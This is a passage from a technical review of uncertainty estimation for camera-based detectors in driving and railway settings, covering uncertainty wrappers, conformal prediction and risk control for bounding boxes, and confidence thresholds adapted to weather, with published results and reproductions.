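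A decision tree's uncertainty estimates can also jump abruptly. In one example from Gerber and colleagues, the estimate is 16% at a distance of 11.450 metres and 43% at 11.451. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisor that replaces a model's output with a worst-case value whenever its uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. If that limit lies between 16% and 43%, a millimetre of noise in the distance could make the supervisor switch back and forth. The paper also describes a limit that varies with the situation, for example by allowing more uncertainty at low speed, but this does not remove the jump.

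Gerber and colleagues tried to reduce the jumps in the estimate at the boundaries between groups. In a fuzzy decision tree, an input can belong partly to several groups. For a pedestrian 8.76 metres away, one group with an estimate of 38% gets a weight of 0.5, and two groups with estimates of 8% and 24% get 0.25 each. The weighted average is 27%, and it changes gradually with distance. A random forest averages many ordinary trees, which makes the jumps smaller but doesn't remove them.

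| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Soft decision tree (gradual weights at each branch) | 0.162 | 0.107 |

The team concluded that softening is a trade-off, mainly because the softened versions were so overconfident. Those overconfidence figures are probably inflated, because the standard calculation groups cases that received the same estimate, and a softened tree gives nearly every case its own. The error rate in a group of one is either 0% or 100%, so a single error after a well-founded estimate of 10% counts as a large underestimate. The Brier scores don't have this problem, and they show a real loss for the fuzzy and soft trees but none for the random forest. A more basic drawback of softening is that a weighted average of several groups' bounds is no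 longer a binomial bound for any group of images.

### Faulty sensors and unlisted conditions

The wrapper depends on its sensors but can tolerate some sensor errors. Suppose 5% of the images for which the sensor reports dry weather were taken in rain. With error rates of 0.2% in dry weather and 1.7% in rain, the group's overall rate is about 0.28%. If the developers sort the calibration images by the sensor's readings, their bound already accounts for these mistakes, but it stops being valid if the sensor gets worse after calibration. For example, a rain sensor that always reports dry weather would make the wrapper use the dry-weather bound in a downpour. The pedestrian study did not test the effect of sensor errors, because CARLA supplied the exact weather settings.

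Conditions that nobody listed are a harder problem. Suppose 1% of the calibration signs have stickers covering part of them, and the model gets half of those wrong. These errors add 0.5 percentage points to the error rate, which the bound includes even though no sensor detects stickers. But the wrapper gives a clean sign and a covered sign the same estimate. In a city where 10% of signs have stickers, the errors add 5 points, so the bound is too low.

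A general check for unfamiliar data can catch some of these changes. *SafeML*, a method from 2020, compares the statistics of operating data with those of the training data. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) builds on it, and Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes how it works. The developers corrupt images with effects such as blur and fog, measure how far each batch of 50 images differs from the training data, and fit a curve that predicts the model's error from that distance.

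On ten batches of German traffic signs, the estimate stayed between 0 and 0.11. On photographs of house numbers, it was between 0.88 and 1, but this is an easy test because those photographs look so different from street scenes. In a more realistic test of person detection, using a YOLO detector trained on COCO photographs, the estimate was at most 0.15 on COCO and between 0.43 and 0.47 on Cityscapes street images. The institute did not report how many people the detector missed on Cityscapes, so the result shows that the check can distinguish the datasets but not that 0.45 is the right error rate. The check also needs a whole batch of images, and collecting 50 frames at ten frames a second takes five seconds.

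Kläs and colleagues recommend checks for unfamiliar data as a last line of defence but would not include a detection rate for them in a safety calculation. Developers can measure how often a check raises a false alarm on familiar data, but not how often it detects unfamiliar data, because no dataset represents everything outside the scope. For a GPS check, however, they can use trip records to measure how often cars cross the border.

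### Later uses and standards

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compares the wrapper with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and is related to the conformal risk control used for railway signals. The wrapper gave more reliable error estimates for single answers, and combining the two methods gave the best sets. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) applies the wrapper outside driving, to models that classify blood cells. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a transfer project with the automotive engineering company IAV but gives no results.

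Fraunhofer IESE has recently moved towards standards work. Its *UncertAInty* project contributes to ISO/IEC TS 25223, a planned international specification for measuring uncertainty in AI systems. The specification became a registered project in August 2024.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses limited labelled data to calculate confidence intervals for how often perception confuses one state with another. A shield uses these intervals and the observations so far to compute which states the system could be in, and blocks any action that might be too dangerous. In four case studies, this made the system safer than existing methods did. The safety guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals.

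## Railway signal detection with a statistical guarantee

The uncertainty wrapper estimates how often a model misclassifies a traffic sign, but it does not correct a badly placed box. On a train, the box must include the signal's lit lamp because a second model reads the signal from the area inside the box. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) enlarges the boxes around French railway signals by a margin measured on labelled images, so that the boxes cover the signals at a chosen average rate. High-speed lines already show signals inside the cab, but equipping the whole network this way would cost too much. Drivers on secondary lines still read signals beside the track, and a camera could help them.

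### Boxes with their own error estimates

An older approach has the detector predict how far off its own box may be. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Can We Trust You?*, did this for a detector that finds cars in laser scans. For each number that describes a box, such as its position or length, the network gives an estimate u and a variance σ². If y is the true value, training minimises

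½ (y − u)² / σ² + ½ ln σ².

A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but raises the second term, so the best variance equals the expected squared error.

With calibrated variances, 90% of true positions would fall inside the 90% intervals. On the KITTI driving dataset, most of the intervals were too narrow at high confidence levels. Calibration also tended to get worse late in training, while the predicted positions became more accurate. Three corrections lowered the average calibration error from 0.159. An extra loss term that ties each variance to the squared error lowered it to 0.115, temperature scaling, which here divides each variance by a constant, to 0.059, and isotonic regression to 0.011. On nuScenes, which has different sensors and locations, the correction fitted on KITTI lowered the error only from 0.218 to 0.120, but refitting it on 1% of the nuScenes data lowered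 it to 0.030.

These corrections treat each number separately. If each side of a box independently had a 95% chance of lying within its interval, all four sides would do so for only 81% of boxes. Real errors are often related, however. For cars straight ahead, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between errors in position and length, because the detector located the near end of a car well and the far end poorly. The corrections also give no guarantee for a calibration set of limited size.

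### A margin measured on labelled images

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, gives such a guarantee for any detector and without assuming a normal distribution. For each detected signal in the calibration set, Andéol and colleagues measured how far all four sides of the predicted box would have to move outwards to contain the true box:

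R = max(x̂_min − x_min, ŷ_min − y_min, x_max − x̂_max, y_max − ŷ_max)

The hats mark the predicted coordinates. For n signals and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest value of R, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 signals and a failure rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 12 pixels, the software moves every side of every new box outwards by 12 pixels.

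The margin that a new signal needs is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it is at most 12 pixels with a probability of at least 90%. This assumes only that the signals are exchangeable, meaning that the new signal could swap places with any calibration signal without changing the probability of the data.

Earlier methods calculated a separate margin for each side and allowed each a failure rate of α/4. This Bonferroni correction is safe however the four errors are related, but it is usually too cautious. For the detector DiffusionDet, separate pixel margins covered 96% of detected test signals, while the common margin covered 92%, closer to the 90% target. The common margin also needed smaller boxes, with a stretch of 1.53 instead of 1.88. (Stretch is the square root of the enlarged area divided by the original area, so 1.53 means sides roughly 53% longer.)

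A fixed margin of ten pixels on each side doubles the width of a distant signal 20 pixels wide but adds only a tenth to one 200 pixels wide. The margin can instead be proportional to the box's width and height, but this makes large boxes grow a lot. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal margins with the older approach. The method divides each calibration error by the detector's own predicted uncertainty, finds the conformal limit q for these ratios, and gives a new box a margin of q times its predicted uncertainty. The predicted uncertainties don't have to be calibrated. If they were all twice as large, q would be half as large and the margins would stay the same. On three driving datasets, this method raised the overlap with the true boxes by up to 19% compared with fixed margins, without losing coverage.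 *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal margins to runways.

All these margins cover only objects that the detector has found, so a detector that found one signal perfectly and missed all the others would need no margin. Among the railway detectors, a YOLOv5m fine-tuned on signals needed the smallest margin, with a stretch of 1.33, because it returned few boxes and placed them accurately.

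### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction counts each case as a success or a failure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to losses that can take intermediate values, such as the share of signals in an image that the boxes fail to cover. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as a setting λ becomes more cautious, for example through a wider margin or a lower operating threshold. Engineers choose a budget α and take the least cautious λ for which

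n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(λ) is now the mean loss on n calibration images. The expected loss on a new image from the same source is then at most α.

The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the new image having the worst possible loss of 1. Rearranging the rule gives

R(λ) ≤ α − (1 − α)/n.

With a budget of 20%, the mean loss may be at most 19.2% with 100 images and 19.92% with 1,000. Smaller budgets require more images. A budget of 0.1% requires at least 999, even if the detector makes no errors on them.

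The proof compares the chosen setting with an ideal one:

1. Imagine that the engineers also knew the correct labels for the new image. Let λ* be the least cautious setting that keeps the mean loss over all n + 1 images within α.
2. The new image's loss is at most 1, so every setting that satisfies the rule also keeps the mean over all n + 1 images within α. The chosen setting is therefore at least as cautious as λ*, and its loss on the new image is no higher.
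3. λ* depends on the n + 1 images as a group, whichever of them is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. The expected loss at λ* therefore equals the mean over the group, which is at most α.

The proof also requires the most cautious setting to keep the loss on every image within the budget. Otherwise λ* may not exist.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation is an average over the calibration data as well as the new case. A single calibration set can therefore produce a setting whose loss exceeds the budget, whereas the uncertainty wrapper's bounds hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated a test on medical images 1,000 times, with 1,000 calibration images and a budget of 10%. The mean loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the measured loss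 would have been above 11% in roughly one run in six.

### Signals on 41 French lines

The railway team first tried box corrections in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023). For the larger study, they took frames from 41 online videos of French railway lines, each about an hour and a half long. They used a ready-made detector with a low threshold to select frames at least five seconds apart, then labelled every visible signal by hand, which gave 3,414 images with 3,508 signals. This selection left out scenes in which the detector found nothing, so the dataset may be easier than a random sample of a journey.

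The team tested three ready-made detectors, YOLOv5m, DETR and DiffusionDet, and fine-tuned versions of the first two. They discarded boxes that scored below 0.3 and set a budget of 10%. Three criteria defined an error for a whole image:

- Hausdorff: the boxes fail to cover at least 75% of the image's signals completely.
- Box recall: the loss is the share of signals that the boxes don't cover completely.
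- Pixel recall: the loss is the average share of each signal's area left uncovered.

The table gives the stretch needed with margins in pixels.

| Detector | Hausdorff | Box recall | Pixel recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, ready-made | Unattainable | Unattainable | Unattainable |
| DETR, ready-made | Unattainable | Unattainable | Unattainable |
| DiffusionDet, ready-made | 9.83 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
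| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 25.96 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 7.74 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

If both sides grow in proportion, DiffusionDet's 20 by 40 pixel box becomes 31 by 62 under pixel recall, 64 by 129 under box recall and 197 by 393 under the Hausdorff criterion. Andéol and colleagues judged the Hausdorff boxes unusable in practice.

Missed signals cause much of this growth. These criteria count them, but a margin can cover a missed signal only by expanding a neighbouring box to include it. If a detector finds one signal and misses another 300 pixels to the side, the box around the first has to grow by about 300 pixels. Since the same margin applies to every image, a few such cases can enlarge all the boxes.

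If the detector returns no box, there is nothing to enlarge, so the loss stays at 1 for any margin. This is why the ready-made YOLOv5m and DETR could not meet the budget with the fixed threshold of 0.3. For the 1,914 calibration images, the rule allows a mean loss of 9.95%, so 191 images with signals but no boxes are enough to put the budget out of reach. Fine-tuning solved this problem for both detectors, although YOLOv5m then needed very large boxes. The fine-tuned DETR had an average error of 12% to 13% on the test images, which is above the budget, but with 1,000 images each for calibration and testing, chance could explain the gap.

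The small boxes produced under the weaker criteria are also less reassuring than they look. A pixel-recall loss of 10% could mean that every box cuts off a tenth of its signal, or that one signal in ten is missed entirely and the rest are fully covered. Images without signals count as zero loss. If they made up a third of the data, a 10% limit on average loss would allow an average loss of 15% on the images that do contain signals.

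### Calibrating the threshold before the margin

A lower operating threshold would have given the two failing detectors more boxes to work with. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, therefore introduced a method, SeqCRC, that calibrates the threshold first:

1. Find the highest threshold at which the loss from having too few boxes stays within its budget.
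2. Match every real object to its nearest remaining box, and find the smallest margin that keeps the loss from uncovered objects within a separate budget.
3. Give each box a set of possible classes, just large enough to keep the loss from wrong classes within a third budget.

One loss for the first step is the shortfall in boxes divided by the number of real objects, so an image with four objects and three boxes has a loss of 0.25. This loss ignores where the boxes are. In a scene with three pedestrians, three boxes on a parked car would give a loss of zero. The second step counts those pedestrians as uncovered unless the margin is wide enough for the boxes to cover them.

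Because both steps use the same images, the threshold depends on the calibration images but not on the new one, so the new image is no longer interchangeable with the others when the margin is chosen. The team therefore calculates two thresholds. The detector uses the one from the ordinary rule, while the margin calculation uses a slightly higher one, found without the term 1/(n + 1). With 100 images and a 20% budget, the two rules allow mean losses of 19.2% and 20.2%. The ideal threshold from the proof lies between the two thresholds. The higher threshold leaves fewer boxes, which should raise the losses in the second step, so the margin is, if anything, too wide.

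Extra boxes can increase those losses, because a new box can become an object's nearest match and still fit it less well than the old one. The method therefore replaces each loss with its highest value at that setting or any more cautious one, a correction that Angelopoulos and colleagues had proposed. This restores the guarantee but makes the boxes and class sets larger.

The team tested SeqCRC on COCO photographs, with 2,500 for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They set budgets of 2% for too few boxes and 5% each for position and class. The last two add up to a joint budget of 10%. In the main comparisons for DETR, the joint loss was between 8.3% and 10.0%. How useful the output was depended heavily on how the team defined the "nearest" box:

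| Matching by | Boxes per image | Stretch | Classes per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised IoU | 26.4 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Position and class | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

Matching by position gave tight boxes but left 44 possible classes for each, while matching by class gave fewer classes but looser boxes. The best compromise still left almost nine classes per box. When the team doubled the joint budget to 20%, the compromise gave a stretch of 1.04 and about one class per box. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that COCO's validation images may also have influenced the choice of the ready-made detectors, which would weaken the guarantee.

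### Reproducing the COCO results

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reran four of the 92 published configurations for another detector, YOLOv8x, using the official code and the same joint budget of 10%. Each cell below gives the published value, then the new one.

| Matching and coverage criterion | Boxes per image | Stretch | Classes per box |
|---|---|---|---|
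| Position, pixels | 11.7 / 11.5 | 3.87 / 1.30 | 41.7 / 40.6 |
| Class, pixels | 18.9 / 18.0 | 20.6 / 17.7 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| Both, pixels | 11.7 / 11.5 | 4.54 / 1.24 | 67.6 / 66.8 |
| Both, whole boxes | 18.9 / 18.0 | 6.12 / 2.56 | 40.8 / 38.3 |

The numbers of boxes and classes agree closely with the published ones, and the joint losses again stayed within 10%. The stretch was smaller than published in every configuration. Taylor and colleagues traced this to a probable error in the official code, which rescales YOLO's boxes incorrectly when it processes images of different sizes together. The detector had an average precision of 45.1 when it processed images one at a time but only 10.7 in batches of eight. When they reran the third configuration in batches of eight, the stretch rose from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54. This result makes the explanation convincing, although the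 check used only 600 images and one configuration.

The 2025 paper concluded that YOLOv8 keeps fewer boxes than DETR but needs much larger margins. The difference in margins is probably due to the software error. The published losses still stayed close to their budgets because the calibration widened the margins enough to compensate for the misplaced boxes. A team that checks only whether the losses meet the budget could miss a serious fault in its detector, so it should also check the size of the margins.

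### An average over images

The guarantee applies to the average loss over new images from the same source as the calibration set. It gives no probability for the particular image in front of the train, and Andéol and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee the error rate for each image without further assumptions. For example, if 5% of images show fog and the detector misses half the signals in them but only 7.9% in all other images, the average miss rate is still 10%. One remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of weather.

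Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a moving train, because successive frames show the same signal and a route outside the 41 lines may have different surroundings. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) addresses changing data by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble current conditions. But its bound includes a penalty for the remaining difference between the data sources, and Taylor and colleagues note that nobody knows the size of this penalty in practice.

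A budget of 10% is far too high for reading signals on a driverless train. In the railway study, Andéol and colleagues thought conformal prediction alone was unlikely to reach low enough error rates and called for better detectors and larger datasets. Under the rule for n images, a budget of one in a million would require at least 999,999 calibration images, all without error.

Neither the railway study nor SeqCRC limits false alarms. In one COCO image, DETR labelled the moon as a kite, but the result still counted as a success because the boxes covered all the real objects. The ordinary rule can't control precision, because lowering the threshold can raise precision by adding a correct box or reduce it by adding a wrong one. Replacing precision with its worst value at any more cautious setting generally fails, because that value is too low to meet a useful budget. *Conformal Risk Control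 under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can rise and fall like this. With SeqCRC, engineers can count the false alarms on their calibration images, but they can't set that number separately from the budget for misses.

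## Setting the confidence threshold for the current weather

Calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of weather keeps a high miss rate in fog from being averaged out by good results on clear days. However, it requires labelled images from every condition, and the car has to detect which condition it is in. How far the threshold should move also depends on whether a given confidence score corresponds to the same probability of a correct detection at night as on a clear day, which varies between detectors.

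### Calibration from clear days to night

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from another driving dataset, ACDC. The table gives the calibration error by score (D-ECE) in per cent, and the share of average precision each detector lost at night.

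| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average precision lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 | 50% |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 | 63% |

Faster R-CNN and DETR started out badly calibrated and got worse in every adverse condition. The three YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated throughout, although they lost more than half their average precision at night. YOLO11m's pedestrian detections were about as reliable at night as on clear days (74% precision versus 75%), but it found far fewer pedestrians (36% recall versus 55%).

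The low YOLO figures may understate the calibration error. The study doesn't state the lowest score it counted, and detectors of this type return many boxes with scores close to zero. Suppose 900 of 1,000 boxes score 0.01 and nine of them are right, while the other 100 score 0.8 and 70 are right. The D-ECE is only 1%, even though the scores that a planner would use are 10 percentage points too high.

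DETR's result is also hard to interpret because the model may have needed more training, like the Cityscapes baselines that Kuzucu and colleagues corrected. Its average precision on clear days was 28%, compared with 68% for YOLO11m. The clear images also come from a different dataset than the others, so the changes reflect different places and cameras as well as weather.

A threshold chosen in clear weather can fail in rain even if the detector's scores still separate right boxes from wrong ones equally well. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, combined four laser-based detectors and rejected boxes whose average confidence fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold on clear scenes from nuScenes so that, on average, at most 10% of the accepted boxes in a frame would be wrong. The measured share of wrong boxes was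 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain.

The chance that a right box ranked above a wrong one did not fall (it went from 0.84 to 0.86). But 42% of all boxes were wrong in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather, so the same threshold let more of them through. (The rain scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.)

### A threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues used YOLOv8x, trained on COCO photographs, without modifying it. For each kind of weather, they applied conformal risk control, which SeqCRC also uses in its first step, to find the highest confidence threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects at or below 20%, with a required IoU of 0.5.

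They tested this on BDD100K and on DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand. On DAWN, they repeatedly calibrated on a random half of the images and tested on the other half.

| Test images | Source of the threshold | Objects missed | False positives per image (FPPI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All DAWN weather together | 25.1% | |
| DAWN, each weather | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
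| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | |
| BDD100K, night | The same conditions | Within the 20% budget | 43–117 |

With one threshold for all of DAWN, the miss rate in fog exceeded the budget in 98% of 200 random splits. Fire detection has the same problem. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) set thresholds for two detectors to miss at most 5% of images with fire or smoke. Both met the target overall but missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which is often the first sign of a fire.

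Separate thresholds for each kind of weather remove this weakness. If the miss rate is at most 20% in every kind, it is at most 20% in any mixture of them, so an unusually foggy month can't push it above that limit.

At night, however, between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even when the software kept every box that scored at least 0.001. If 18% are already missed, the threshold can lose only another 2% under a 20% budget, so it has to admit almost every box. No threshold could meet a 10% budget, because at least 11% of objects are missed before it is applied.

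The gain is also modest. A night image of a city street in BDD100K contains about 11 labelled vehicles and people, according to the counts in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026). Cutting the miss rate from 36% to 20% therefore finds about two more objects per image, but it can add more than 100 false alarms, too many for a planner to brake for.

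The car also has to recognise the weather before it can choose a threshold. Taylor and colleagues tried to do this from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog, the condition in which the shared threshold had failed.

A formula can avoid weather categories altogether. In *Adaptive Guidance Semantically Enhanced via Multimodal LLM for Edge-Cloud Object Detection* (2025), a multimodal language model estimates the brightness b of a scene and the share o of it that is hidden, both from 0 to 1. The software then lowers a baseline threshold τ₀ to

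τ = τ₀ − a₁(1 − b) − a₂o.

This needs no calibration set for each condition, but nothing ties the constants a₁ and a₂ to a miss rate.

### How many images each condition needs

Every extra weather category leaves fewer calibration images per category. Under conformal risk control with n images and a budget α, the mean loss on the calibration images may be at most α − (1 − α)/n.

| Calibration images | Highest mean miss rate, 20% budget | Highest mean miss rate, 5% budget |
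|---|---|---|
| 3 | Unattainable | Unattainable |
| 4 | 0% | Unattainable |
| 10 | 12% | Unattainable |
| 19 | 15.8% | 0% |
| 50 | 18.4% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 19.2% | 4.1% |

Three images are too few to certify a threshold, even if the detector misses nothing in them. The rule allows for the detector missing everything in the next image, which would make the average miss rate over four images 25%, above the 20% budget. Four images are enough only if the detector misses nothing in them, since the same worst case then gives an average over five of exactly 20%. The halves of the DAWN categories held roughly 90 to 130 images each, for which the rule allows an average miss rate of 19.1% to 19.4%. The measured miss rates were close to that.

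Large datasets can have too few images of rare conditions. BDD100K has almost 80,000 labelled images, but only 143 are labelled "foggy", and 16 of those were taken at dawn or dusk. Sixteen images could support a 20% budget but not a 5% one. Merging them with the daytime fog images would solve the shortage but could hide a higher miss rate in poor light.

These counts are valid only if the images are independent, and frames from the same recording are not. Patel and Jung had 968 frames of daytime rain, but the frames came from only 24 recordings of about 20 seconds each. After they split the recordings into parts for choosing and testing thresholds, each part had 9 to 12 rain recordings.

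Patel and Jung also wanted a stated confidence instead of a guarantee on average. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below α, a team needs at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

independent units without an error, or about 3/α. This is the zero-error bound from the uncertainty wrapper, solved for n. A 20% limit takes 14 units instead of four, and a 1% limit takes 299. Twelve perfect recordings could show only that the error rate in rain is below 22%.

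In their study, 168 of 240 tests comparing distance, weather and dataset gave a definite answer when they counted frames, but only five did when they counted recordings. A carmaker that wants separate thresholds for rain, fog and snow should therefore plan its data collection by number of journeys, ideally on different days and roads.

### The price of a miss

With a miss budget, engineers fix the share of misses and accept whatever number of false alarms results. Taylor and colleagues propose fixing the exchange rate between the two errors instead. If a miss costs as much as λ false alarms, the total cost is

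λ × (number of misses) + (number of false alarms).

Suppose a box has probability p of being a real object. Keeping it costs an expected 1 − p false alarms. Discarding it costs an expected λp, because with probability p the object becomes a miss. Keeping the box is the better choice if

1 − p ≤ λp, or p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 9, a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the software keeps every box with a probability of at least 0.1. Among ten boxes at exactly 0.1, one is real and nine are not, so keeping them all produces nine false alarms and discarding them all produces one miss, which is equally bad. The threshold is 0.5 if a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, and 0.01 if it is 99 times as bad.

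Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 implicitly sets λ, the weight of a missed object relative to a phantom one. If F* is the best F1 that a detector can reach, then λ = 2/F* − 1. On BDD100K, λ was about 1.8 for the per-box version of the rule, so tuning for F1 there treats a missed pedestrian as less than twice as bad as a phantom one.

The cost rule does not depend on weather, so if the probabilities are calibrated in all conditions, the best threshold is the same in sunshine, fog and darkness. This explains why separate thresholds were necessary to keep the miss budget but brought no gain in total cost, which was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. At night the detector gives many real objects a very low score or no box at all. To keep a miss budget, the software must recover some of these objects however many false alarms this adds, while the cost rule recovers only those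 that are worth the added false alarms. The remaining misses need a different remedy, such as driving more slowly or relying more on another sensor.

The rule uses the same λ for all objects, although a pedestrian ten metres ahead matters more than a parked car in the distance. Engineers could set λ by class and position, which would give each group its own confidence threshold.

### When the probabilities are wrong

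The cost rule works only if p is right. Taylor and colleagues estimate p with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each box, the trees use 68 numbers, including the box's score, size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes, and values from inside the detector. The team trained them on 3.34 million boxes from 21,831 BDD100K images.

On other BDD100K images, the calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. That is an average over about 150 boxes per image, most of which probably have stated probabilities near zero, so the boxes close to the cut are a better test. If a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms (λ = 10), the cut is at a stated probability of 9.1%. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes near that cut were real. Discarding 100 such boxes would create 17 misses, which count as much as 170 false alarms, while keeping them would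 create 83 false alarms.

In effect, the rule discarded boxes with a true probability below 17%, which corresponds to a λ of about 4.9. The engineers had asked for misses to count ten times as much as false alarms, but in fog they counted only about five times as much. When the stated probabilities are too high, the rule keeps too many boxes instead. Suppose λ = 9 and boxes with a stated probability of 0.1 are real only 2% of the time. Keeping 100 of them avoids two misses, which together count as much as 18 false alarms, but produces 98 false alarms.

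A constant error of this kind would be easy to correct by changing λ. An error that varies with the weather is worse, because it gives the car a different trade-off in each condition that nobody chose. Correcting it would require calibrating the detector for each condition. For fog, this would take labelled fog images and a way to recognise fog.

The team has measured the results for separate thresholds and the calibration errors above. It also found that adding the detector's internal values lowered the cost by 2.8% on BDD100K, compared with trees that used only the score and the surroundings of each box. Much of the evaluation is still to come. The team plans to recalibrate for each condition and to make the most important comparison, between the full per-box rule and one plain threshold, for λ from 1 to 100.

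Taylor and colleagues also plan to apply conformal risk control to λ itself. The software would use the λ chosen by the driver or engineer, or the smallest λ that meets the miss budget in the current weather, whichever is larger. This would restore the guarantee, but it would probably also bring back the many false alarms at night.

### Inferring the detector's behaviour from one image

Becker and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, avoid naming the weather. Their method, Detector Operating Behavior Inference (DOBI), looks at a single unlabelled image and predicts the recall, precision and false alarms that the detector would have at every threshold in conditions like these. They trained it for a small person detector, YOLOv10-Nano, in three steps:

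1. Take 7,836 COCO photographs of people and make damaged copies with 17 effects, such as noise, blur, fog, snow and pixelation, at three strengths each.
2. Run the unchanged detector on all the copies. For each effect, use the labels to calculate recall, precision and FPPI at 201 thresholds.
3. Train a small network to predict these curves from the detector's internal features for one image.

At runtime, the network receives the features of the current image, and the software picks the threshold with the highest predicted F1. Each curve describes a weather condition rather than a single image, because measuring a detector's recall on an image requires labels. If the features fit two conditions equally well, the best prediction is the average of their curves, so confusing two conditions does little harm if they affect the detector in the same way.

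The team tested DOBI on damaged copies of 1,650 other photographs. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 18 conditions, which include undamaged images. The scores in the other columns are calculated on all images together.

| Threshold | Macro F1 | Recall | Precision | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen on undamaged images | 0.6407 | 51.2% | 88.8% | 0.148 |
| Fixed, chosen from the average curves | 0.6536 | 55.6% | 81.7% | 0.285 |
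| Inferred from each image | 0.6604 | 56.6% | 79.9% | 0.327 |
| Oracle: best for each condition, using test labels | 0.6620 | 56.5% | 80.0% | 0.324 |

DOBI closed 93% of the gap between the ordinary fixed threshold and the oracle. But a single lower threshold, chosen with damaged images in mind, achieved about two thirds of that gain without any monitor. All of the improvement came from higher recall, with about 1.4 extra false alarms for each additional person found, which is a good trade-off for a car. The same predicted curves could also be used to optimize an objective with a higher λ, which Becker and colleagues did not test.

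The gains were small for weather and larger for other kinds of damage:

| Condition | Best threshold | F1, fixed threshold | F1, inferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.27 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.810 | 0.806 |
| Snow | 0.18 | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| Frost | 0.18 | 0.721 | 0.729 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.11 | 0.441 | 0.484 |
| Glass blur | 0.08 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Pixelation | 0.05 | 0.354 | 0.410 |

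In simulated fog, the best threshold was almost the same as on undamaged images. DOBI lowered the threshold to 0.22 on average and did slightly worse than the fixed threshold. A formula that lowers the threshold whenever an image looks bad would also set it too low in fog.

Results in real weather were similar. On BDD100K, the detector's curves for vehicles in daytime rain, snow and cloud differed from those on clear days by about as much as two samples of the same condition differed from each other. The curves for night were clearly different, but a separate threshold for night raised F1 by at most 0.014. Versions of DOBI trained on the type of road and time of day gained 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people over a fixed threshold. These results agree with the cost comparison by Taylor and colleagues, although the two teams used different detectors and measures. When the relative weight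 of each type of error is fixed, adapting the threshold to ordinary weather seems to achieve little.

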